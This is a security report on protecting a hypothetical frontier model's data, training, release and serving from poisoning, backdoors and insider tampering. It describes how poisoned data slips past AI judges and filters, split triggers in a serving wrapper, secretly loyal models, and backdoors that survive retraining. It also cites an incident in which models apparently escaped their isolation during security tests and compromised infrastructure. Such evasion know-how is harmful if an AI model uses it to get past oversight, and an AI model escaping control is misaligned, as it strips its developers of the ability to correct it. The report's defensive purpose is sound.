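The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during post-training. The poison was slanted comments in public discussions. Models with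 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. None of these experiments went above 13 billion parameters, so Heron's developer can't safely rely on either trend.

### What a 99.9% filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how accurate a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text, and assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are still enough for a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. That is about 287 million tokens, or only 0.00029% of the text.

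| Attacker's position | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| Outsider facing a filter that catches 99.9% | 250,000 |
| Outsider facing a filter that catches 99% | 25,000 |
| Insider who knows how to write text that always passes | 250 |
| Insider who can add documents after screening | 250 |

The last two rows follow from the same assumptions. Raising the filter's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means an outsider's attack takes ten times as much work, but it does nothing against someone who can add files after the filter has run.

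The estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and the backdoor they tested only produced gibberish. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which would raise the total to 420 million tokens but leave the number of documents the same. The estimate also treats each document's outcome as independent, but 250,000 documents by one attacker would probably resemble one another, and staff who found a few could search for the rest.

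Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never rejects clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it rejected 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of data. The rejected pile would contain about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one, so staff who read a sample of it would probably never notice the attack.

### Poison with nothing to find

A filter works only if poisoned data looks different from clean data. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait.

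Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, still answered in English. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The ordinary lists probably gave the model a contrast, from which it learned to connect the hidden trait with the name.

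It is safer to test a contractor's dataset in the mixture that Heron will train on than to train a small model on the dataset alone and look for odd behaviour. Testing the dataset alone would have found nothing in this case, because the poison worked only after someone added clean data.

Subliminal learning usually works only if the model that writes the data and the model trained on it come from the same base model. An outsider is unlikely to have Heron's unreleased base model, but an insider may be able to use it to write the poisoned data.

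The Phantom Transfer attack can work even when the model that writes the poisoned data and the model trained on it don't share a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model answer thousands of everyday questions briefly while following a hidden instruction to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the target. The rest looked like ordinary material for teaching a model to be concise, such as an answer defining an API as "A software intermediary." Training on data written by Google's Gemma 3 still made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favor the target.

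The researchers tried eleven defences on the data. One, an AI judge given the target and exact details of how the attack worked, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, although it had caught every poisoned sample in two older attacks. Another had a second model reword every answer. The table gives the share of questions such as "Name your favourite religion" to which GPT-4.1 replied with the target. After training on clean data, the share was close to zero.

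| Target | A random 10% of data removed | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewording sometimes weakened the attack but didn't reliably stop it. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the result for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

These numbers should be read with caution. The attackers had already used the same judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, to delete suspicious samples, so it predictably found little in what remained. The test fairly represents an insider who can run the developer's own filter, but it is harsher than most outsiders could arrange. Defences that didn't use this model also failed. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments.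 An insider who ran a whole synthetic-data project could supply such a dataset, but other data would normally dilute it. Draganov and colleagues still planted a backdoor with a dataset that was half clean. They didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

Openly harmful poison is easier to find. The AI monitor that Lamerton and Roger used could identify it, though less precisely as they diluted it to about 3% of the data. They gave the monitor 100 conversations at a time, so about three would be poisoned at that level. If only 0.00029% of the data were poisoned, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poison, so a monitor would have to read the whole dataset.

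In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues keep outside data in an isolated staging area until software and human reviewers have both screened it, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside data. They add that nobody has yet solved how to remove a backdoor completely after training. Heron's developer therefore needs controls that establish where each file came from and whether anyone has changed it, because these controls work even when nobody can recognise the poison.

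### Keeping data unchanged after screening

If a contractor delivers a million documents for Heron's post-training, the receiving system should compute a hash of each file on arrival, before any employee can edit it, and compare the hash with one that the contractor sent separately. The system should then save the files in write-once storage, which blocks later changes and deletions. An administrator must not be able to lift that restriction alone. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate places, so that damage at one site doesn't destroy the only good version.

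Write-once storage makes legitimate corrections more cumbersome. An engineer who finds a mistake has to save a new version beside the old one, which takes more space. Like any dataset edit, the new version also needs a second person's approval.

The training program should recompute the hashes from the data it is about to use. If it checks a working copy on Monday and reads it on Friday, someone can change the copy on Wednesday. Repeating the check at regular intervals also helps the developer learn of a change before the run begins.

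Hashes alone can't detect tampering throughout the pipeline, because screening legitimately changes the dataset. The developer also needs a log that records, for every transformation, the hash of the input, the program and its settings, and the hash of the output. In this example, a program removes 150,000 duplicates from the million documents, leaving 850,000. The poison filter rejects another 8,500, leaving 841,500. If the next program receives 841,750, somebody has added 250 documents after screening.

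A careful insider who adds 250 poisoned documents would delete 250 clean ones to keep the count the same. The hash would still change, and a program can flag any step whose input hash differs from the previous step's output hash. If the insider controls the machine that runs the filter and records a false output there, a second team can detect this by rerunning the step on the stored input. Rerunning a filter is much easier than replaying training, since most text-processing programs give the same output every time. Filters that are AI models may score a few borderline documents differently on other hardware, so the developer should save the original scores and closely examine any document that passes in one run and fails in the other.

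The log also helps if poison comes to light months later. Investigators can work backwards through the steps and find out where it entered.

### Labelling synthetic data

Each document from the web should carry its URL and collection date. For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model wrote each sample, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own output.

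Each generated sample's label should include the hash of the model's weights, the full system prompt and the settings, as well as the model's name. In both the German and the Phantom Transfer experiments, the bias came from an instruction in the system prompt, so poisoned and clean samples could have carried the same model name. The generating program should write the label automatically, since an engineer who is poisoning data can type a false one.

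With these labels, the developer can limit how much of Heron's training data comes from its own base model, and give that data extra scrutiny. If a model that generated some of the data later turns out to be compromised, the developer can find everything it wrote. Without the labels, a model with a secret loyalty could pass that loyalty to its successors through synthetic data, and nobody would know which samples to suspect. But Phantom Transfer demonstrates that data can be unsafe even when its label shows that an unrelated model wrote it.

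### Checking that the filters still work

An insider may find it easier to tamper with a filter than to get past it. They could replace it with a less accurate version or raise the score at which it rejects a document. If the filter is an AI model, they could poison its training data so that it never learns to recognise their text. The approval rule for filter updates and a log that nobody can alter make a swapped filter or a changed setting hard to hide. These controls help less against a filter poisoned during training, because the poisoned version is the one whose hash was approved.

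The developer can test the filter directly by mixing known malicious documents into the incoming data and counting how many get through. If it plants 1,000, a filter that catches 99.9% should miss about one, and a filter that somebody has weakened to 99% should miss about ten. If the developer investigates whenever five or more get through, a healthy filter will cause a false alarm in about one test in 270, and the weakened filter will go undetected in about 3% of tests. With only 100 planted documents, the weakened filter would catch all of them in more than a third of tests.

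The people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which samples are planted, or a dishonest maintainer could make the filter catch only those. A separate team should write new samples for each test and keep a list of their hashes. That team must also remove every planted sample that gets through the filter, or the developer will poison its own model. The transformation log should record that removal like any other step.

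Planted samples reveal when a filter has become worse overall, but they are unlikely to reveal that an insider has changed it to ignore a single rare phrase, because the testers would have to guess the phrase. Someone has to read the filter's code and examine its training data to find such a change. Planted samples also can't test for poison that no filter can recognise, such as the poison in Phantom Transfer.

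### Limiting who knows how the filters work

An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works has to guess what will pass. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing this knowledge between teams. For example, one team could build the spam filter while another searches for hidden messages. A dishonest member of either team could then write text that passes their own team's filter, but the other team's filter might still catch it.

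They acknowledge that dividing the filtering among teams slows the work and may produce worse filters. If a useful document keeps disappearing, the engineer who needs it may have to ask several teams which filter rejected it, and the teams can't easily compare methods. The division also leaves fewer people able to notice tampering. If someone loosens the spam filter and the next team receives 2% more documents than usual, that team can't tell whether a colleague changed the filter or a new supplier sent cleaner data. Only the few people who know the whole pipeline could work it out, and one of them may have made the change.

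Heron's developer should therefore keep secret the details that would help an attacker most, such as the exact rejection scores and the planted samples, and let more people know the general design. It also needs at least two reviewers, from different teams, who can read every filter and the full transformation log but can't change either. Any reviewer could leak what they know to an outside attacker, so they should be among the most closely vetted staff. That risk is smaller than the risk of leaving the whole pipeline to one person whose work nobody else can check.

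## Checking that the released model is the approved one

Clean data and a training run free of tampering give Heron's developer a checkpoint worth approving. Evaluators, conversion engineers and the operations team then each work with their own copy. The release gate has to ensure that these copies are all the same model, or differ only in ways the developer intended.

### The release gate, step by step

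The candidate has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so it takes up two terabytes, split into 100 shards of 20 gigabytes. A later conversion stores about 93% of the weights in four bits each and leaves the rest unchanged, which produces the 600-gigabyte version that the servers load. The table uses invented two-character codes in place of manifest hashes.

| Step | What the developer does | Manifest |
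|---|---|---|
| Name | Hashes the 100 shards and the settings files, and lists them in a manifest | 9c |
| Test | Loads exactly the files in that manifest and ties the results to its hash | 9c |
| Approve | Has two independent people read the results and sign the hash | 9c |
| Convert | Runs the conversion on two separate build systems and compares the outputs | 9c becomes 41 |
| Test again | Tests the 30 converted shards | 41 |
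| Sign | Has the approvers accept the new results, then signs the new manifest | 41 |
| Deploy | Lets the servers load only the files in the new manifest | 41 |
| Keep checking | Compares the running copies with the new manifest | 41 |

Evaluators often request a model by a label such as "heron-latest". Tests can take days, and if an engineer moves the label to a newer checkpoint halfway through, the results will cover two different models. Someone can also move the label deliberately to hide a tampered model. The test program should therefore request 9c instead of the label, recompute the hashes as it loads the files, and stop if any hash differs.

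Conversion changes every shard's hash, so the approval of 9c doesn't cover the converted model. Four bits can hold only 16 values, so the converter normally rounds each weight to the nearest one. If an insider made it pick the second-nearest for a few million chosen weights, the changes would look like ordinary rounding. The developer should treat conversion as a signed build step and record the input manifest, the conversion program, its settings and the output manifest. Some converters decide how to round by running sample text through the model. For those, the record also needs a hash of the text, or the second build system can't reproduce the result.

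Two matching conversions show that 41 came from 9c, but 41 may still behave differently. Rounding can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and an attacker could prepare weights that pass every test at full precision but misbehave once rounded. Before the second round of tests, the developer should decide how far the scores may differ from the first round. Repeating the tests becomes expensive if Heron runs on several kinds of chip, each with its own converted version. To save money, the developer could run every test on the version most customers will use and only the safety tests on the others.

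### Weight swaps

Checking the signature when a server loads Heron stops an attacker who puts different weights on the disk, but not one who puts back an old release with a known flaw, because the old signature is still valid. Each server therefore needs a record of the one manifest currently approved for its product, and perhaps a short list of earlier versions that the on-call engineer may restore.

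If a server hashes the files on its disk and then reads them again to load them, an attacker can switch them between the two reads. The server should instead hash the data as it enters memory. A processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would need ten minutes for 600 gigabytes, and thirty processors hashing one shard each would need 20 seconds, which is fast enough to do at every start.

The weights could still change after loading. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash for every later answer, so it relies on the hardware to protect the memory from then on. *AttestLLM* (2025), which covers models running on users' own devices, rechecks a few layers at intervals. If an intruder altered one of 100 layers and each round checked five at random, the change would have a 36% chance of going undetected for 20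 rounds and about a 5% chance for 60. Restarting every server daily from the signed files is simpler and removes any tampering that exists only in memory.

### Grok's changed prompts

Heron's answers also depend on its system prompt, its routing rules, the safety filters that block some requests and replies, and the wrapper program that assembles each prompt and formats the answer. An insider can alter any of these without changing the weights.

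xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, described two such changes in 2025. In February, Grok temporarily refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, according to Fortune (2025).

After the second, more serious change, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of Grok's response bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain how they got around the review.

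xAI announced three new measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI traced this to an update to code upstream of the bot, which had added old instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI did not call the change unauthorised, and it looks like an accident, but it exposed a weakness in the first of May's measures. The programmer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the published prompts, which the company updated by hand.

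A hash check on Grok's weights would have passed throughout. Hashing the prompt file might not have caught the July change either, because other code added the old instructions. The check has to cover the fixed instructions as the model receives them, after all the surrounding software has run.

Heron's gate therefore needs a second manifest for the whole service. It lists 41 and the hashes of the prompt, wrapper, routing rules and filters, and two people approve it. Microsoft already does part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential AI service has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. Prompts change more often than weights, so the developer will want fewer tests for a prompt change, but it should still require two approvers.

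### A tampered wrapper around clean weights

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tests how well an attacker could hide a change in the wrapper. The researchers altered only the wrapper and a settings file it reads, not the models, and compared a clean service with three tampered ones. A condition written openly in the settings file worked, as did a trigger placed only in the wrapper, but anyone who inspected the settings file or the wrapper could find them.

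The third version split the condition between the two files. The wrapper contained a fragment of text and the settings file contained only hashes, so neither looked suspicious on its own. When both matched, the wrapper changed the model's finished answer, for example by adding text at the start. The researchers ran this logic on fifteen language and vision-language models, some available only through a company's servers. It works regardless of the model because it runs outside the model.

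The attack has practical limits. The hidden condition also needs a secret key that the attacker supplies while the service is running, so the attacker must control a setting on the live machine as well as the two files. Any real edit to the wrapper's code breaks the match and disables the attack. The wrapper must also contain the instructions that alter the answer, which a careful reviewer could question even without knowing what triggers them. The proposed defence is a small program that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour while the model runs. For Heron, the service manifest would handle the verification, provided reviewers read the wrapper and settings together before approving them.

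### Confirming which model is answering

Everything so far relies on the servers to report accurately what they loaded. Remote attestation can provide better evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware measures the serving program at launch. The program then hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed attestation evidence. Anyone who has checked the program's source code has reason to believe the hash and can compare it with the approved one.

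*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this method slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. But it remains vulnerable to physical attacks, as the training cluster is, and some of a developer's own data-centre staff have the access to attempt one. It also depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the method works only on particular GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

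Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the hardware, but they are also slow for answering questions. *FlashProve-Next* cites a system that takes 71 to 93 times as long, per GPU, to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt. That system also proves the calculation for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The real model sometimes gives a different answer, and then an honest company can't produce a proof.

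A developer with its own trusted copy of Heron can more easily check a server by comparing its output with the copy's. A model chooses each token partly at random, but a server running the same model with the same random seed should make nearly the same choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to detect a model that has been secretly compressed to four bits. Given 300 tokens from an honest server and 300 from a compressed one, the test ranks the compressed output as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. If the server also supplies a small fingerprint of its internal calculations, two tokens are enough. The reported tests cover compression, bugs and sampling errors, not backdoors, but changed weights should also alter some of the choices.

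Customers have neither the weights of a closed model nor the seed, and usually see only text. Several tests try to identify the model from its text, mostly to catch companies that sell access to one model and answer with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. Scoring requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can use the test only on open models. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. The table gives the share of dishonest services it caught with 200 ordinary requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

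| Model secretly used instead | For 5% of requests | For 10% | For 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from Qwen's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most for tampering. The test nearly always failed to detect the previous release of the same model when the developer's own platform served it, and a backdoored copy of Heron would probably be closer to the real Heron than a previous release would be. On ordinary chats, the output of Lamerton and Roger's main secretly loyal models differed from the original model's by less than 0.006 nats per token, on a scale where zero means identical. An attacker can also send only a few requests to the tampered copy. If it answered one request in 1,000, an audit of 200 requests would have an 82%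 chance of never reaching it. If it answered only requests from one government department, an outside auditor would never reach it.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) checks which model a service is running by asking it for random numbers. Models' answers aren't truly random, and the pattern differs from model to model. When a different model answered 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, though this covers only pairs of models that differed enough. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, because they had compressed it differently or used different low-level code. A flag therefore doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. A cheater could also evade these tests, since other researchers have trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Referential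 Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tests based only on software are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

Heron's developer should therefore rely on hashes and attestation, use same-seed comparisons as a spot check, and leave text-only tests to customers who have no better method.

### Could testing the model replace these controls?

If a test could show that Heron had no backdoor or secret loyalty, the developer could relax many of its controls on staff, data and code. Recent attempts to build such a test have made the most progress when the auditor had access to the weights or the training data.

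With neither, auditors get poor results. Lamerton and Roger questioned seven loyal models in five ways, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. In 3,150 replies, they didn't detect the loyalty once, although a third of the attempts used knowledge of the condition that activates it. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about but not the condition, they detected the loyalty in at most 17% of any model's replies, and in at most 3% when the model's poisoned training data was diluted with ordinary chats.

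An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor has to compare many politicians to find a real favourite. Testing 25 possible beneficiaries under 40 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, which is why Lamerton and Roger consider a full search impractical.

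The training data gave auditors more evidence. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that the AI monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, only one of the three top-rated conversations was, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to just a third of the poisoned conversations in its sample of 100. The other two were clean, and at that rate a million conversations would produce roughly 20,000 false alarms. These counts are tiny, so the true rates could be quite different. Planting the loyalty took far more data than planting a simple backdoor. About 900 examples were enough to make a fixed trigger phrase work every time, whereas the loyalty took some 60,000 conversations and then appeared in about 70% of the situations meant to activate it. An attacker who has to slip in that much data gives the filters and the transformation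 log more chances to expose it.

An auditor with access to the weights can search for a backdoor in a different way. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, find the directions in which the model changed most, and translate them into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. In 11 of 12 tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, their best method put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones.

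Attackers who expect the search can hide a backdoor from it. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like the base model on ordinary text, methods that compare outputs or internal activity mostly missed the backdoor, while the weight comparison still worked. When the model's internal units were reordered, which doesn't change its behaviour, the weight comparison failed and the other methods mostly worked. No single method withstood both tricks. An auditor can run both kinds of method, but an attacker may be able to combine the tricks. Khilar's scan found none of the 16 backdoors whose maker had adapted to it. In eight of those, readings from some individual parts of the network still pointed to the trigger, so combining the readings better might find some of the missed backdoors.

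A search for backdoor triggers can also flag a phrase in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained clean control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their search method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, because both kinds of model had learned to recognise it. An auditor still has to test whether a flagged phrase changes the model's behaviour.

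All these comparisons need a base model that the auditor trusts. Heron's developer can compare the finished model with its own pretrained checkpoint to look for changes planted in post-training. But if the attacker poisoned pretraining, the base model already contains the backdoor, and subtracting its weights from the finished model's may remove the evidence.

A backdoor that passes these checks may still be detectable when it runs. Many services speed up a large model with a small draft model, which predicts the next few tokens for the large one to accept or reject. *SpecGuard* (2026) raises an alarm when the large model rejects unusually many of these tokens, because a clean draft model doesn't predict the backdoor's output. In the main experiments, the method missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. Those backdoors worked nearly every time they were triggered, and one that worked only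 occasionally would be harder to catch. Short, harmless answers also set off false alarms. The method can fail completely if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so Heron's developer shouldn't train the two models on the same unchecked data.

Testers who find a suspicious loyalty may still be unable to tell where it came from. In July 2025 xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked for a view to match. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites what appears to be this behaviour as a reason to study secret loyalties. Anyone could observe it by asking Grok a question and watching it search, but only xAI's records of its data, prompts and training could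 show whether someone had put it there.

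## Responding to a suspected compromise

A developer that suspects tampering will usually have only a warning sign at first, such as a checkpoint that doesn't match the training log or a login that nobody can explain. It has to act before it knows what happened, and some obvious first moves, such as restarting the servers, can destroy evidence.

### The order of work

Heron's responders should first stop all log deletion and copy the logs to a system that no suspect can reach. Many logs expire automatically, and an insider may be able to make them expire sooner. A hash chain can reveal missing entries but can't restore them. The responders should also save the weights from the memory of any suspect server before anyone restarts it.

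Next, the responders cut off access. If an attacker is still changing files, this can't wait until the copying is finished. They suspend every account that could have made the suspicious change, including accounts used by programs, and end any open sessions. They also have to look beyond the system where they found the problem. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that a superficial search can leave an attacker active elsewhere indefinitely.

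The responders then replace every credential the attacker could have copied. Business Standard quotes the security company CloudSEK as saying that a malicious package can disappear in minutes while stolen credentials stay usable for weeks or months. They should create the new credentials on clean machines, or malware may copy those too. Signing certificates can take longer to replace, as OpenAI found when its users needed weeks to update their apps.

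Responders next work out the earliest time anyone could have tampered, which may be long before the first change they can find. At LiteLLM, the attacker published a malicious release in October using a key that had leaked in May, so an investigator should assume tampering could have begun in May until the logs rule out use of the key before October.

The responders list everything produced since that time, including checkpoints, programs, datasets, signed files, test results and approvals. They keep an item only if they can confirm it without relying on a suspect system. For example, they can keep a program if a second build system reproduces it exactly. Backups need the same scrutiny, and NIST recommends checking them for signs of compromise before restoring anything.

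Preparation makes the response faster. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data, and CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* advises companies to list their AI assets and set up a specialist response team before an incident. Heron's access map already supplies much of the asset list.

### Why suspects must not run the inquiry

The people who know a compromised system best are often among those who could have compromised it. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and cloud administrator at Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment. According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he used his administrator access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of company data and changed the log retention settings to hide it. He then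 joined the team repairing the damage and, while working on it, posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $1.9 million.

After the FBI searched his home, Sharp planted false news stories that blamed an outside attacker, and Ubiquiti lost more than $4 billion in market value within two days. He received a six-year prison sentence (Paganini, 2023, *Former Ubiquiti employee gets 6 years in jail for stealing confidential data*). In the ByteDance case, colleagues say the suspect attended the meetings about the damage.

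At Heron's developer, anyone who could have made the suspicious change should answer the investigators' questions but shouldn't search the logs alone or hold the only copy of any evidence. If that rules out everyone who understands the system, the developer needs outside help. OpenAI sought such help after an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI,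 2026).

### Rebuilding software and rolling back a model

Microsoft explains that when ordinary software misbehaves, responders trace the fault to a defect in the code, patch it, and rerun the same input to prove that the fix works. If someone has tampered with Heron's training program, engineers can delete the malicious lines and rebuild it from clean source, probably within a day.

Removing poisoned documents from the dataset doesn't remove what Heron has already learned from them, and its weights, unlike code, have no malicious line to delete. The reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering and retrain from there.

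Suppose Heron's training run is expected to take 100 days. An insider tampers with it on day 60, and the developer finds out at the end of day 90. Each day of training costs about $440,000 on a cluster of Beam's size, at the earlier assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| What the developer can trust | Training lost | Cost of lost training | Run ends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the end of day 59 | 31 days | $13.7 million | Day 131 |
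| Checkpoint from the end of day 39, because the tampering could have happened at any time from day 40 | 51 days | $22.6 million | Day 151 |
| No checkpoint | 90 days | $39.8 million | Day 190 |

These figures assume that training resumes at once, but the developer first has to find out how the insider got in and close that route, or the same thing could happen again. Each day the cluster sits idle adds another $440,000.

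Restarting from the day-59 checkpoint saves about $26 million compared with starting again. Keeping every thousandth training state would take the 350 drives calculated earlier, or $175,000 at an assumed $500 each. A developer that kept only the last 20 days of checkpoints would have none from before the tampering. The checkpoint also has to be the original, so its hash should have been stored outside the training team's control before day 60.

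In the second row, the developer could replay days 40 to 60 to find the altered segment. But replaying all 21 days would take about as much computing as it could save, so responders should start with the most suspicious segments.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a tampered model, though a developer with a lot of money at stake may be tempted to try it and keep the model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this on language models, found that backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training may have taught those models to recognise their triggers better.

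Researchers later studied agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made an agent send a user's private data to an attacker. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service tasks, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones made the attack work 97% of the time, but adding 40 had no effect. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, poisoning 1% of the examples made the attack work 99% of the time.

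The researchers then took models trained on far more poisoned data, a quarter or half of the examples, and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena, where the clean examples came from the same dataset the researchers had poisoned. A backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might have faded faster. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a model trained on 5% poisoned data, which made the agent better at its tasks but left the backdoor intact. The agent was rewarded only for finishing the task, which it could do while leaking data.

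Clean fine-tuning worked better in a study of coding agents by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. It removed most of the backdoor's effect, but the reinforcement learning that followed did not remove the rest. In one test on their largest model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during this second stage. They also found that an attacker can strengthen a backdoor in advance so that much more of it survives.

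A responder who has found the poisoned documents will often know the trigger, which allows a more precise repair. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edits the weights to cancel the difference. The method also protects the internal patterns that make the model refuse harmful requests, because these overlap with the backdoor's. It reduced the models' general ability by less than 1% on average. It worked least well on backdoors designed to make the model refuse, and it can't remove a second backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

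To remove a backdoor whose trigger was unknown, Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This usually removed the original backdoor too, but traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when its behaviour was normal again.

| Treatment | Does the defender need the trigger? | How often the backdoor worked afterwards |
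|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning (Boisvert and colleagues) | No | Over 90% |
| Reinforcement learning (Boisvert and colleagues) | No | 99.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning (Zhan and colleagues) | No | 7% to 20% |
| Clean fine-tuning of a strengthened backdoor (Zhan and colleagues) | No | 21% to 74% |
| Clean fine-tuning (Kim and colleagues) | No | 65% to 69% |
| Weight edit (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 2% to 5% |
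| Second backdoor, planted and removed (Huang and colleagues) | No | Under 5% in 35 of 40 cases |

The same treatment works much better on some backdoors than on others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which backdoors with short triggers nearly vanished after one round of safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several. The models in the table are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

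The researchers could also measure their success because they knew the triggers, which Heron's developer may not know. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. So although further training may reduce the danger for a few weeks, the developer should still retrain Heron from a trusted checkpoint.

### When the model has already helped to build its successor

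Now suppose the developer misses the tampering, releases Heron, and finds out only after Heron has spent 90 days writing code and training data for its successor, Heron 2. Rolling back Heron would leave that code and data in place.

The code is easier to check because people can read it. If Heron's agents made 1,000 changes a day and 20 of those affected sensitive code, as in the earlier example, reviewers have 90 days of sensitive changes to read again, or 1,800 in total. Neither Heron nor Heron 2 can help with this review, and ten pairs of reviewers, each pair reading two changes a day, would need another 90 days. The developer may therefore prefer to undo the less useful changes.

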